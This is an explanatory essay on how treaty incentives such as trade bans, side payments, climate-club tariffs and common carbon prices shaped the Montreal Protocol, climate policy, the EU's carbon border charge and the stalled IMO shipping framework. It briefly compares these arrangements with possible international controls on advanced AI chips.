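Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, acknowledge that the standard model of treaties cannot explain the Montreal Protocol's high membership. In their example, five of ten countries sign, and the treaty achieves only about a fifth of the gains from full cooperation. They describe several changes to the model that raise membership, including a proposal by Barrett to tie the public good to a club good such as trade. This gives countries a reason to join because others can refuse to trade with a country that stays out, even though they cannot exclude it from the benefits of a healthy ozone layer.

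Suppose ten countries would each lose 4 by joining a treaty, after counting the benefit each gets from its own cuts. Each member's cuts are worth 1 to every other country. If all ten join, each gains 9 from the others' cuts and loses 4, so each is 5 better off than with no treaty. But any one country could drop out, avoid losing the 4 and still gain the 9, so nobody joins.

Now suppose the members refuse to trade with outsiders, and trade with each member is worth 1. A country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it joins, so it only has to compare the cost of joining with the trade it would lose by staying out.

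| Other countries that have joined | Trade lost by staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Stay out |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Stay out |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Join |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | Join |

A country joins once more than four others have joined. Each new member increases the loss from staying out, so the rest then follow. A country that left the full treaty would save 4 but lose 9. The first country to join, however, would lose 4 and gain no trade. Universal membership and no membership are therefore both stable, and the dilemma has become a coordination game.

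The minimum number of ratifications for entry into force helps countries get past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only when six countries have ratified it, the first five risk nothing by ratifying, because nobody has to cut until the sixth ratifies. The sixth gives up 4 and gains 5 from the cuts that its ratification triggers. The other four countries would then each lose 6 by staying out.

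The example assumes that members give up nothing by refusing to trade with outsiders. If instead trade with every country is worth 1, a country with six others inside and three outside gets 6 − 4 = 2 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it will wait until seven have joined. Fewer members are needed if some are large. In the simpler version, two founding members whose trade was worth 3 each would be enough to bring in everyone else. The Montreal Protocol started with the United States and Western Europe, which made most of the world's CFCs and bought a large share of the world's manufactured exports.

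A threat to cut off trade also has to be believable, since carrying it out usually hurts both sides. The protocol's members had their own reasons to follow through. Without a trade ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have undercut the members' companies and undone part of their cuts. Nordhaus's proposed tariff on countries that stay out of a climate agreement would lack this close link to the problem, because it would apply to all their goods.

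### The Multilateral Fund

China and India did not sign the Protocol in 1987. They had used few CFCs, they expected to build many refrigerators, and rich countries had caused nearly all the damage so far. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply, and China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries pay into the Fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. The amended treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this help, which gives those countries some leverage over the donors.

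The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without a controlled chemical. For example, a refrigerator factory might spend $1 million on new equipment and $100,000 more a year on coolant, but save $40,000 a year in electricity. If the Fund covers two years of running costs, the grant is $1 million plus two years of net running costs at $60,000 a year, or $1.12 million. The Fund deducts what the factory would have spent anyway on replacing old machines, and does not pay for any share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country. It has also paid to close chemical plants, set up national ozone offices and train technicians and customs officers.

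In the ten-country example, a grant that covers 3 of the 4 units cuts the cost of joining to 1, so a country joins once two others have. The payments and the trade ban therefore reinforce each other.

An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries, elected every year, oversees the Multilateral Fund's spending. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. Every three years, a panel of technical experts estimates how much money developing countries need to comply, and the parties then set a new budget. The budgets that the Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, or roughly $170 million a year. The Fund has paid out less than this, because the total counts unspent money again when governments carry it into the next budget.

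Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous period. The Ozone Secretariat counts only $360 million of this as new contributions, with the other $335 million carried over. Experts had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates said the new sum did not reflect real needs. The United States had argued for less. According to the campaign group EIA, it repeatedly called the previous budget too high and expected the Executive Committee to approve little more than half of it. The amount carried over lends that argument some support, though slow approval does not show that developing countries needed less.

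### Results

The treaty has 198 parties, which is every country in the world. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The phase-down of HFCs is at an earlier stage, but *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

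The ozone layer heals slowly because the old chemicals stay in the air for a long time. Their level over Antarctica has fallen since 2000 by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization co-sponsors a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recent estimates put recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

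The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026), the American agency for weather and the oceans, attributes this to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

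Part of the delay comes from the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments assumed only 0.5 percent of this material would escape and that production would decline. Actual emissions are much higher, and Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the resulting delay at about seven years.

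#### The CFC-11 episode

Governments report their own production and use, so a country or company could hide some of it. Air samples provide an independent check. Since 2010, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and its concentration should have been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. From this they calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or a quarter, so somebody was probably making the gas again. Their measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

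In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut illegal production, and by 2019 world emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

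So a serious violation was detected and reversed under the treaty without sanctions. But the cheating went on for about five years before anyone announced it, and scientists could locate the source only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no such stations, and at the 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments failed to agree on how to run new ones or on new measures against illegal trade. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions are well above what countries report, and asked for voluntary data-sharing and more research.

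### Why it worked

Barrett credits the treaty's trade ban, minimum participation rule and payments. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, doubt that the early cuts owed much to these incentives. They compared countries' CFC emissions in 1986 and 1989, before the treaty could have forced anyone to cut, and found that many countries had already cut more than it required. Richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each country was choosing the level of protection that suited it. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded what governments wanted to do anyway.

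American estimates from the time support this view for at least one country. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the treaty with a policy in which the United States made the same cuts alone. The figures cover effects on the United States up to 2165, mostly deaths from skin cancer, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
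| The United States cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |

Estimates that reach almost two centuries ahead are uncertain. But even if the benefit were a tenth as large, the United States would have gained more than six times its costs by acting alone. No country has had such an obvious reason to act alone in cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

Self-interest explains much less about the countries that joined later. The ozone layer thins least over the tropics, and dark skin gives some protection against skin cancer, so many developing countries had less to gain. China and India joined only after other countries had offered money. South Korea had expanded its CFC production, but it also exported goods to the treaty's members, and it joined in 1992 when it risked losing those markets. Murdoch and Sandler's data end before any of this happened, and cannot rule out that some companies cut CFCs early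 because they expected the treaty.

The effects of the trade ban are harder to separate from those of the Fund, since both took effect in the early 1990s. Rich countries all joined without receiving anything from the Fund, but many would probably have joined without a ban too. The Kigali Amendment offers a partial test because its ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 parties have ratified it and 22 have not. Most countries therefore joined long before staying out would restrict their trade. They may have been anticipating the ban, but money, pressure from other governments and the arrival of better coolants probably influenced them more.

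Other accounts emphasise the role of the chemical industry. A few companies dominated the market, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It was well placed to sell the replacements, which were more expensive and harder for small competitors to produce. But DuPont had shelved much of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when it saw no market for them as long as CFCs were legal and cheap. The treaty created that market, and so helped bring about the cheap substitutes that contributed to its success.

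These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The richest countries acted first out of self-interest, and the trade ban and the payments gave others reason to join. Substitutes kept the cost of joining low enough for those incentives to work. If joining had cost 12 instead of 4 in the ten-country example, no country would have joined to avoid losing trade with the other nine.

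### Ozone and advanced AI

Advanced AI resembles CFCs in having few producers and a supply chain that governments can control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A group of countries that included the main suppliers could refuse to sell the machines and chips to nonmembers, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. The ban might be more effective than the one on CFCs, because far fewer countries could build a leading chip factory than a CFC plant. Its success would depend less on the number of members than on whether every important supplier took part. The ban could also backfire by giving a large country without access to chips a strong motive to develop its own, as China is already doing.

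The treaty's method of tightening its limits could also apply to AI. Governments that disagree about AI's risks might first accept modest limits and a rule that lets a large majority tighten them as evidence comes in, without a new ratification each time.

But AI has no cheap substitute. DuPont could sell a different gas to the same customers, and people's refrigerators still worked, whereas a company that agrees not to build a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. That loss, together with the lead that its government might give up, could outweigh any loss of trade from staying out. The lack of a substitute also complicates the proposed funds for AI, since nobody can work out the incremental cost of leaving a model unbuilt as the Multilateral Fund can for a refrigerator factory.

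AI also lacks an agreed measure of harm like the scores that let negotiators write the ozone schedule in tons. The easiest quantity to count is the computing power used to train a model, but better methods get more capability out of the same computing power every year. The exemption for raw materials shows how long a mistaken number can stay in a treaty, and a threshold for AI could be out of date before the treaty took effect. Cheating would also be harder to discover, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to sample. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century, so scientists could find it years after someone released it.

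## Climate clubs: tariffs on countries that stay out

The parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders but went on trading everything else. A similar ban would do little to cut carbon dioxide emissions, because most come from power stations, vehicles and other sources that serve domestic users. Nordhaus therefore proposed in 2015 that countries form a "climate club" whose members would all charge the same tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. Each member would keep its carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, say $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax, a market in emission permits or both.

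The club would charge the same tariff rate on a solar panel from a non-member country as on a load of steel. The rate doesn't depend on the emissions from making each product because the tariff is meant to change a government's decision about joining, and a country's emissions harm the others whether or not they come from making exports. A country that adopts half the minimum carbon price would still face the full tariff, so each government must choose between joining and staying out.

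### Why the penalty comes from outside the climate problem

In Barrett's models, treaty members can punish a country that cheats only by cutting their own emissions less, which hurts them too. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty. An external penalty uses a different relationship between the countries, such as trade. For example, countries that want to protect whales could put a duty on goods from a country that keeps hunting them. Trade suits this purpose because every country gains a great deal from it, and the members can withhold part of that gain from one country at a time.

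Unlike a trade ban, a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, if that country buys enough to influence prices. Suppose a country imports 100 crates of goods at $10 each and then imposes a 4 percent tariff. To keep their customers, the foreign sellers drop their price to $9.80, so buyers pay $10.19 with the tariff and take 98 crates. The buyers lose about $19, but their government collects about $38, which leaves the country $19 better off. The sellers lose nearly $20, so the world as a whole is slightly poorer. The country gains only if the tariff is low, because a high one destroys too much trade, and only if the sellers' government does not retaliate with its own tariff.

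### The American decision at $25 a ton

Nordhaus uses the United States to illustrate the incentives, assuming the other high-income countries have already joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
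| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Trade effect of a 4 percent tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, joining the club costs the United States an extra $11.6 billion in abatement and reduces its climate damage by only $3.4 billion, so it is $8.2 billion better off staying out. With the tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

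Most of that swing is the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing imports from countries still outside the club. This gain shrinks as those countries join, and once every country is in, only the threat of the tariff keeps them there. For a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus estimates that leaving a club of all the other countries would cost the United States $10 billion a year. Leaving would still save it only $8.2 billion, because the model assumes that each ton does the same damage however many countries are members. The United States would therefore stay, but by a narrow margin.

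The tariff's cost to an outsider is also surprisingly close to the harm the outsider does. If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million more tons a year and do $16 billion of damage to other countries. If each of the model's regions in turn were the only one outside, the tariffs would cost them $102 billion in total, and they would do $124 billion of harm to others.

### Which clubs hold together

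Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent, for 44 combinations in all. He set the global damage from a ton of emissions equal to the carbon price in each case. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions, acting together, could do better by joining or leaving. He used a computer program to search for stable clubs, rather than compare all 32,768 possible ones. The program started with one club, switched the membership of some randomly chosen regions, and kept the change if all the regions it had switched gained. It repeated this until it found no further improvement.

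With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the program with the countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto, and every run ended with each country acting alone. At prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the gains from cooperation. A 5 percent tariff was almost enough to sustain a price of $50. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With medium tariffs, so many regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join that the $100 target produced a lower global average carbon price than the $50 target.

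A club with a carbon price of $100 a ton fails because the cost of membership grows much faster than the penalty for staying out. In the model, quadrupling both the carbon price and the damage per ton makes the American saving from staying out about 16 times as large, or roughly $131 billion a year. A 10 percent tariff would cost the United States about $50 billion if the loss grew in proportion to the tariff rate. Full participation at $50 a ton would cut emissions by 36 percent, so a club with modest tariffs could cut emissions substantially, but reaching zero would require cheaper technology.

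Six of the 44 combinations produced no stable club, only a cycle among several small ones. Nordhaus expects more of this instability if damage becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold. Several different groups of countries could then keep the world below that threshold, and each country would prefer that another group did it.

### Why Nordhaus rules out side payments

The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to take part, but Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his club because he thinks they would make it unstable. Suppose three regions gain 300 units by cooperating and can divide them by majority vote. If they start with 100 each, the first two can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer the first 120 and keep 180, leaving the second nothing. No division is stable, because two regions can always outvote the third and split its share. Nordhaus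 thinks Kyoto had this weakness, since its national emission limits divided up a fixed total. A single carbon price leaves only one number to negotiate.

The argument depends on members being free to reopen the division. The Multilateral Fund limits this with set formulas for contributions and grants, and it has lasted since the early 1990s. *Side payments*, a study from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, treats payments as a way for a small founding group to attract more members. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, tested a club that sends some of its carbon revenue to poorer regions. South Asia and Africa gained much more than richer regions lost, but free-riding limited the transfers, since donors would prefer to leave if they had to give too much. Payments therefore seem workable if the formula is hard to reopen and the sums are moderate.

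### Retaliation and the founding members

In Nordhaus's model, countries outside the club pay the tariff and do not retaliate. He proposes that the climate treaty amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariff would also have to accept that amendment.

Later models drop this assumption. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modelled 19 countries and regions and let outsiders retaliate with whatever tariffs suited them best. The club's own penalties are also much heavier than Nordhaus's, typically around 17 percent. For three groups of founders, they looked for the highest carbon price at which every other country would still join:

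| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

An ideal worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41 percent, and the largest group achieves about two-thirds of that. With the EU and the United States as founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the founders. Australia and India join last.

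Bourany looked for the combination of carbon tax, tariff and membership that was best for the world as a whole. It was a $110 carbon tax and a 50 percent tariff, with every country inside except Russia and some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. A trade penalty can take away no more than a country gains from trade, and the excluded countries live largely off fossil fuels and trade relatively little else, so a carbon tax would cost them more than any tariff on their goods. If the club taxed their oil and gas directly, it could include everyone. When Bourany let outsiders retaliate together, moderate tariffs were less effective at holding members to a high carbon tax, but a large enough club could threaten a trade war too costly for the outsiders.

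A small club cannot make such a threat. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) therefore proposes asking less of outsiders. A first tier of countries sets its own carbon price, and the rest must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The first tier sets this fraction as high as it can without starting a trade war. In the main version, the United States and the EU form the first tier and charge 60 percent of the global damage from a ton of emissions, while other countries charge 43 percent of that price. If a ton did $100 of damage, the two prices would be $60 and about $26. The first tier is willing to set its price that high because each dollar it adds raises the price in every other country by 43 cents. The arrangement delivers about a third of the ideal abatement, compared with 7 percent if every country acts alone and 9 percent for an ordinary club of the United States and the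 EU. But the United States is now outside the Paris Agreement and is unlikely to found either kind of club at present.

### Law, fairness and the estimates

A uniform tariff on non-members would break two basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which require governments to treat all their trading partners alike and to keep tariffs within the maximum rates they have promised. Nordhaus thinks it unwise to justify the tariff under an existing exception and wants to amend the rules openly, partly to signal that tariffs should not be used this way for other causes. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club meant to comply with the current rules. Members would aim for net-zero emissions by 2050 and put high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive trade with outsiders, while restricting the same sectors at home. WTO law allows some measures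 to conserve natural resources if a country also restricts itself, but the proposal also includes a uniform tariff surcharge, which would be harder to defend.

Poorer countries have a different complaint, that rich countries caused most of the problem and would now force others to help solve it. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reach middle income. In his model, India gains under every combination of price and tariff because it has so much to lose from climate change, but South Africa often loses because its economy is so carbon-intensive. Iverson answers the charge of "neocolonial bullying" by arguing that somebody has to apply pressure, the largest economies are best placed to do it, and the second tier gains the most because it pays the lower price. This is a fair answer on the size of the benefits, but it does not give the second tier any say in setting the terms.

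The results also depend on uncertain estimates, more on those of abatement costs than on the trade figures. Nordhaus varied the tariff rate that would be most profitable for each country by a factor of six, and participation barely changed. Varying the cost of abatement by a factor of three changed the results considerably at carbon prices of $50 and $100. His first model covers only one period. Nordhaus's *Climate Club Futures*, which appeared in a journal in 2021 as *Dynamic climate clubs*, extends it over many periods and concludes that neither trade penalties nor rapid technical progress would be enough without the other.

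### The European Union's carbon border charge

No group of countries has tried a full climate club. The closest is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity imported from January 2026. European producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and importers must buy certificates at a matching price. Importers will start buying them in February 2027, for goods imported in 2026. *How the European Union's carbon tax works, and why BRICS pushed back* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) puts the price at a little over €75 per ton of carbon dioxide in the first half of 2026. Making a ton of steel in India releases 2.54 tons of carbon dioxide, so the full charge would be about €190 per ton of steel. Importers will owe less at first because European producers still get free permits, which the EU plans to withdraw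 by 2034.

The EU's carbon border charge depends on the carbon emitted in making a product, whereas a climate club's tariff depends on the policy of the country that made it. Clothes and medicines from a country with no climate policy enter Europe without the charge, and that country's steelmakers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. India's exports of the covered goods to the EU were only $6.3 billion in 2024.

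A border charge on the carbon in imports is a weak penalty. A typical product carries about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of value, so a carbon price of $100 a ton adds about 3 percent to its cost. Bourany calculates that the charge would have to be about $1,250 a ton to match a 50 percent tariff. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that even the best-designed border taxes would cut world emissions by only another 1.3 percent, which is 3.4 percent of the further cut that full cooperation could achieve. Industries that trade little produce over 80 percent of industrial emissions, and when demand for fossil fuels drops in one place, they get cheaper and people elsewhere burn more. The border taxes in their model are also based on national averages, so no single factory has a reason to cut its emissions. The EU's charge may give factories more reason to do so, because it uses a plant's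 own emissions where it can.

European institutions hope the charge will act partly like a club, and have repeatedly said they want it to push other governments towards equally strict policies, according to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Britain has gone furthest in this direction. It plans its own border charge for 2027, according to Down To Earth's *EU carbon border tax comes into force, raising costs for Indian exporters* (2026), and wants to link its carbon market to the EU's so that each side exempts the other, according to 24tv.ua's *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу* (2026).

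Other partners have mostly objected. In September 2026 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include India, China, Brazil and Russia, cited such charges as an example of "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist measures". India's ministers promised before the COP31 climate summit to maintain their position, and a senior American congressman complained of discrimination against American producers. According to The Business Times' *Can the EU withstand the pushback against its carbon levy?*, China argues that the EU's default figures overstate the emissions of Chinese goods, and it also condemned a plan to cover about 180 more products made from steel and aluminium. Russia has challenged the charge at the WTO, which set up a panel on 25 September (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). The panel will also consider Russia's claim that Europe's free permits are an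 illegal export subsidy.

The early effects on India partly support its complaint. Singh and Agarwal report that India's iron and steel shipments to the EU fell by 13 percent in the first four months of the charge. They also cite estimates from ICRIER, an Indian research institute, that the charge could eventually cut India's steel exports to the EU by 24 percent but the steel industry's global emissions by only about 1 percent, because European mills would make more steel instead. The European Commission wants three-quarters of the revenue, about €1.4 billion a year, for the EU's own budget. Sending that money to the countries most exposed to the charge would address part of the objection without weakening the carbon price.

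These responses are mainly protests and a legal case, which is milder than the trade war that critics of clubs fear. But the charge is narrow, and a tariff on all goods would give other countries far more reason to retaliate. American threats against a proposed levy on shipping emissions suggest how a large power might respond.

### What a club needs

Nordhaus lists four requirements for a successful club: a shared good, a net benefit for each member, a cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. With the later models and Europe's experience, these become more specific tests that one can apply to any shared risk:

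1. Staying out costs a country more than it saves. If the advantage from staying out has no clear upper limit, a club cannot know whether any penalty is large enough.
2. Members lose little by carrying out the penalty, even after outsiders retaliate.
3. The founders control enough of something that outsiders need and cannot easily replace, such as access to a large market or, for AI, advanced chips.
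4. Everyone can tell who meets the standard. A carbon price is public and fairly easy to check, though a government can quietly offset it with subsidies.
5. No essential country is too big to punish. When Iverson assumed that the first-tier countries could not discipline each other, the tiered club's abatement fell by half, from 32 to 16 percent of the ideal.

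## A single global price on shipping emissions

The members of a climate club have to agree on a carbon price before they can penalise anyone for not charging it. Several economists think that all governments should negotiate a single carbon price, instead of national limits like Kyoto's or national pledges like those of Paris. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) proposes that every country commit to the same minimum price per ton of carbon dioxide. Governments would vote on the price, and each could charge it in its own way and keep the money it raised. In 2025 governments came close to pricing emissions from the whole shipping industry, but the United States helped to stop them.

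### One number instead of many quotas

Nordhaus objected to Kyoto because its national limits divided up a fixed total. The negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out the cuts but could not agree on any, so each industrial country submitted its own figure. With a common price, there are no shares to negotiate. Martin Weitzman, an economist who wrote one of the book's chapters, concludes that governments could not get the same benefit by negotiating only the world's total emissions, because they would first have to agree on each country's share.

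A common price also changes what each government wants. A country that bargains over its own emissions limit wants a loose one. When it votes on a price that every country must charge, a higher price still raises its own costs, but it also makes every other country cut emissions more. Cramton and colleagues call this "I will if you will". In the ten-country example used for Kyoto, a country acting alone abates one unit. If it could choose one amount for all ten countries, it would choose ten units each, which is also the best outcome for the group.

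The book illustrates this with a simple game. Ten players have $10 each and pledge money to a pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it, and selfish players give nothing. If the referee instead collects only the amount of the lowest pledge from each player, everyone gives the same amount and gets back double. A player who pledges all $10 then can't lose money and could end up with $20, so even selfish players pledge the full amount.

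Real countries would disagree about the price. Suppose a ton of emissions does $2 of harm to one country, $3 to another and $7 to a third, and the three are otherwise alike. Acting alone, they would charge $2, $3 and $7. If the cost of an extra cut rises steadily, they would want common prices of $6, $9 and $21, because each dollar on a common price brings three times the cuts. A majority vote would settle on $9, which is less than the ideal of $12 but more than any of them would charge alone. Weitzman finds that the price chosen by vote is closer to the ideal when the harm to the median voter is closer to the average.

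A vote cannot make a country join, though, and countries would still gain by free-riding. Cramton and colleagues propose attracting poorer countries with a fund whose payments rise with the agreed price, which would also give those countries a reason to vote for a higher one. Getting other countries to join would probably still require a penalty, such as a club's tariff.

### Laboratory tests

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a test of the idea on 500 people in Munich. Players in groups of four could invest points in a shared project. Each point invested returned less than a point to the investor but more than a point to the group as a whole. In the main experiment the players had unequal amounts to invest, and some gained twice as much from the project as others.

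Before investing, the players had three minutes to negotiate, and anyone could opt out. In some groups, each player chose their own contribution, as governments did at Paris. Other groups had to agree unanimously on what each player would contribute, as governments first tried to do at Kyoto. In the rest, each player proposed a single minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part. The table shows average investment as a share of the amount that was best for the group.

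| What the players negotiated | Promises binding | Promises not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own contribution | 45% | 34% |
| A full list of contributions | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everybody | 83% | 52% |

Between 82 and 89 percent of players joined the talks in every version, so the common minimum did not deter people from joining. The lists did badly mainly because only 43 percent of negotiations over them ended in agreement when promises were binding. A common minimum without enforcement also did better than either alternative with enforcement. Many people keep promises that they could profitably break, although standard theory predicts no investment when promises are not binding.

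When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, the lists did as well as the common minimum, with 58 percent for the lists and 57 percent for the minimum. An equal split was then the obvious answer, and players found it without help. A single number therefore seems to help most when the parties are unequal, as countries are.

This is good evidence about how people negotiate in small groups, but weaker evidence about governments. If nearly 200 countries negotiated under a rule that the lowest proposal binds everyone, one reluctant government could set the price at zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a club of large, willing economies. The experimenters also imposed the form of negotiation, which governments would have to agree on themselves.

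### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, made the closest attempt at a common price. Ships produce nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to reach it. The rules would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

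The framework combines a fuel standard with a charge. The standard limits the greenhouse gases a ship releases per unit of energy it uses, and it tightens over time. It has a looser and a stricter target. A ship that misses them pays for its excess emissions, while one that does better than the stricter target earns surplus units it can sell. News Ghana's *IMO Delays Global Shipping Carbon Rules, Ghana Braces for Impact* puts the charge at $100 to $380 per ton, with the higher rate for emissions above the looser target. The money, perhaps $13 billion, would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping.

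For example, a ship might emit 10,000 tons in a year when the looser target would allow 9,600 and the stricter one 8,300. It would pay $380 on each of the 400 tons above the looser target and $100 on each of the 1,300 tons between the two. The total is $282,000, or about $28 for every ton it emits.

The framework is only a partial test of the common price, because governments had to negotiate two prices, a schedule of targets, and rules about which fuels qualify. The money would also go to an international fund, whereas Cramton and colleagues would let each country keep its revenue. But every ship would face the same terms whatever flag it flew, so governments did not have to divide emissions among countries. Ports can also enforce shipping rules on foreign vessels, so it is hard for owners to escape the rules by registering a ship elsewhere.

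### How the vote failed

In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the draft and 16 oil-producing states voted against it (Schuler, 2025, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern*). Governments met in London that October to adopt it. Before the meeting, three members of the American cabinet threatened countries that supported the framework with measures that included barring ships from American ports, restricting visas and imposing commercial penalties (Global Trade Review, *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*). The United States also threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). President Trump called the charge a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said that the United States would not comply.

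On the last day, Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. Governments voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. Talks in May 2026 and five more days of negotiation in November did not break the deadlock. The December meeting ended without the special session that could have adopted the rules. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that talks will resume in April and October 2027, and that pricing cannot start before 2029. The United States now proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, and Saudi Arabia wants to let shipowners invest in emission-cutting projects instead of paying. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific island state, may take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*.

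The United States threatened countries with tariffs for joining an agreement, the reverse of Nordhaus's proposal to impose them on countries that stay out. Such a threat can be very effective against small countries. One country's vote rarely decides the outcome, and it benefits from a cleaner industry however it votes, but it alone would face the tariff or visa ban. Each supporter therefore has a reason to let the others defy the threat, so resistance is itself a commons problem.

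The threats were probably not the only cause. Greek shipowners worried that they could not buy enough clean fuel to avoid the charges, and the energy consultancy Rystad found that the likely supply fell short of what the rules would require. Greece, Cyprus and Malta had threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. But many delegates from developing countries described the American pressure as bullying, and support fell sharply in six months.

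Majority voting gave the framework limited protection. An adjournment needs only a simple majority, while adopting the rules would have taken two-thirds. Even after adoption, countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have blocked the rules by objecting in writing. The IMO also could not shield its members from tariffs. An international agreement on AI would be similarly vulnerable to opposition from the United States, which could threaten to withhold chips and cloud services as well as market access.

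### When a cap is safer than a charge

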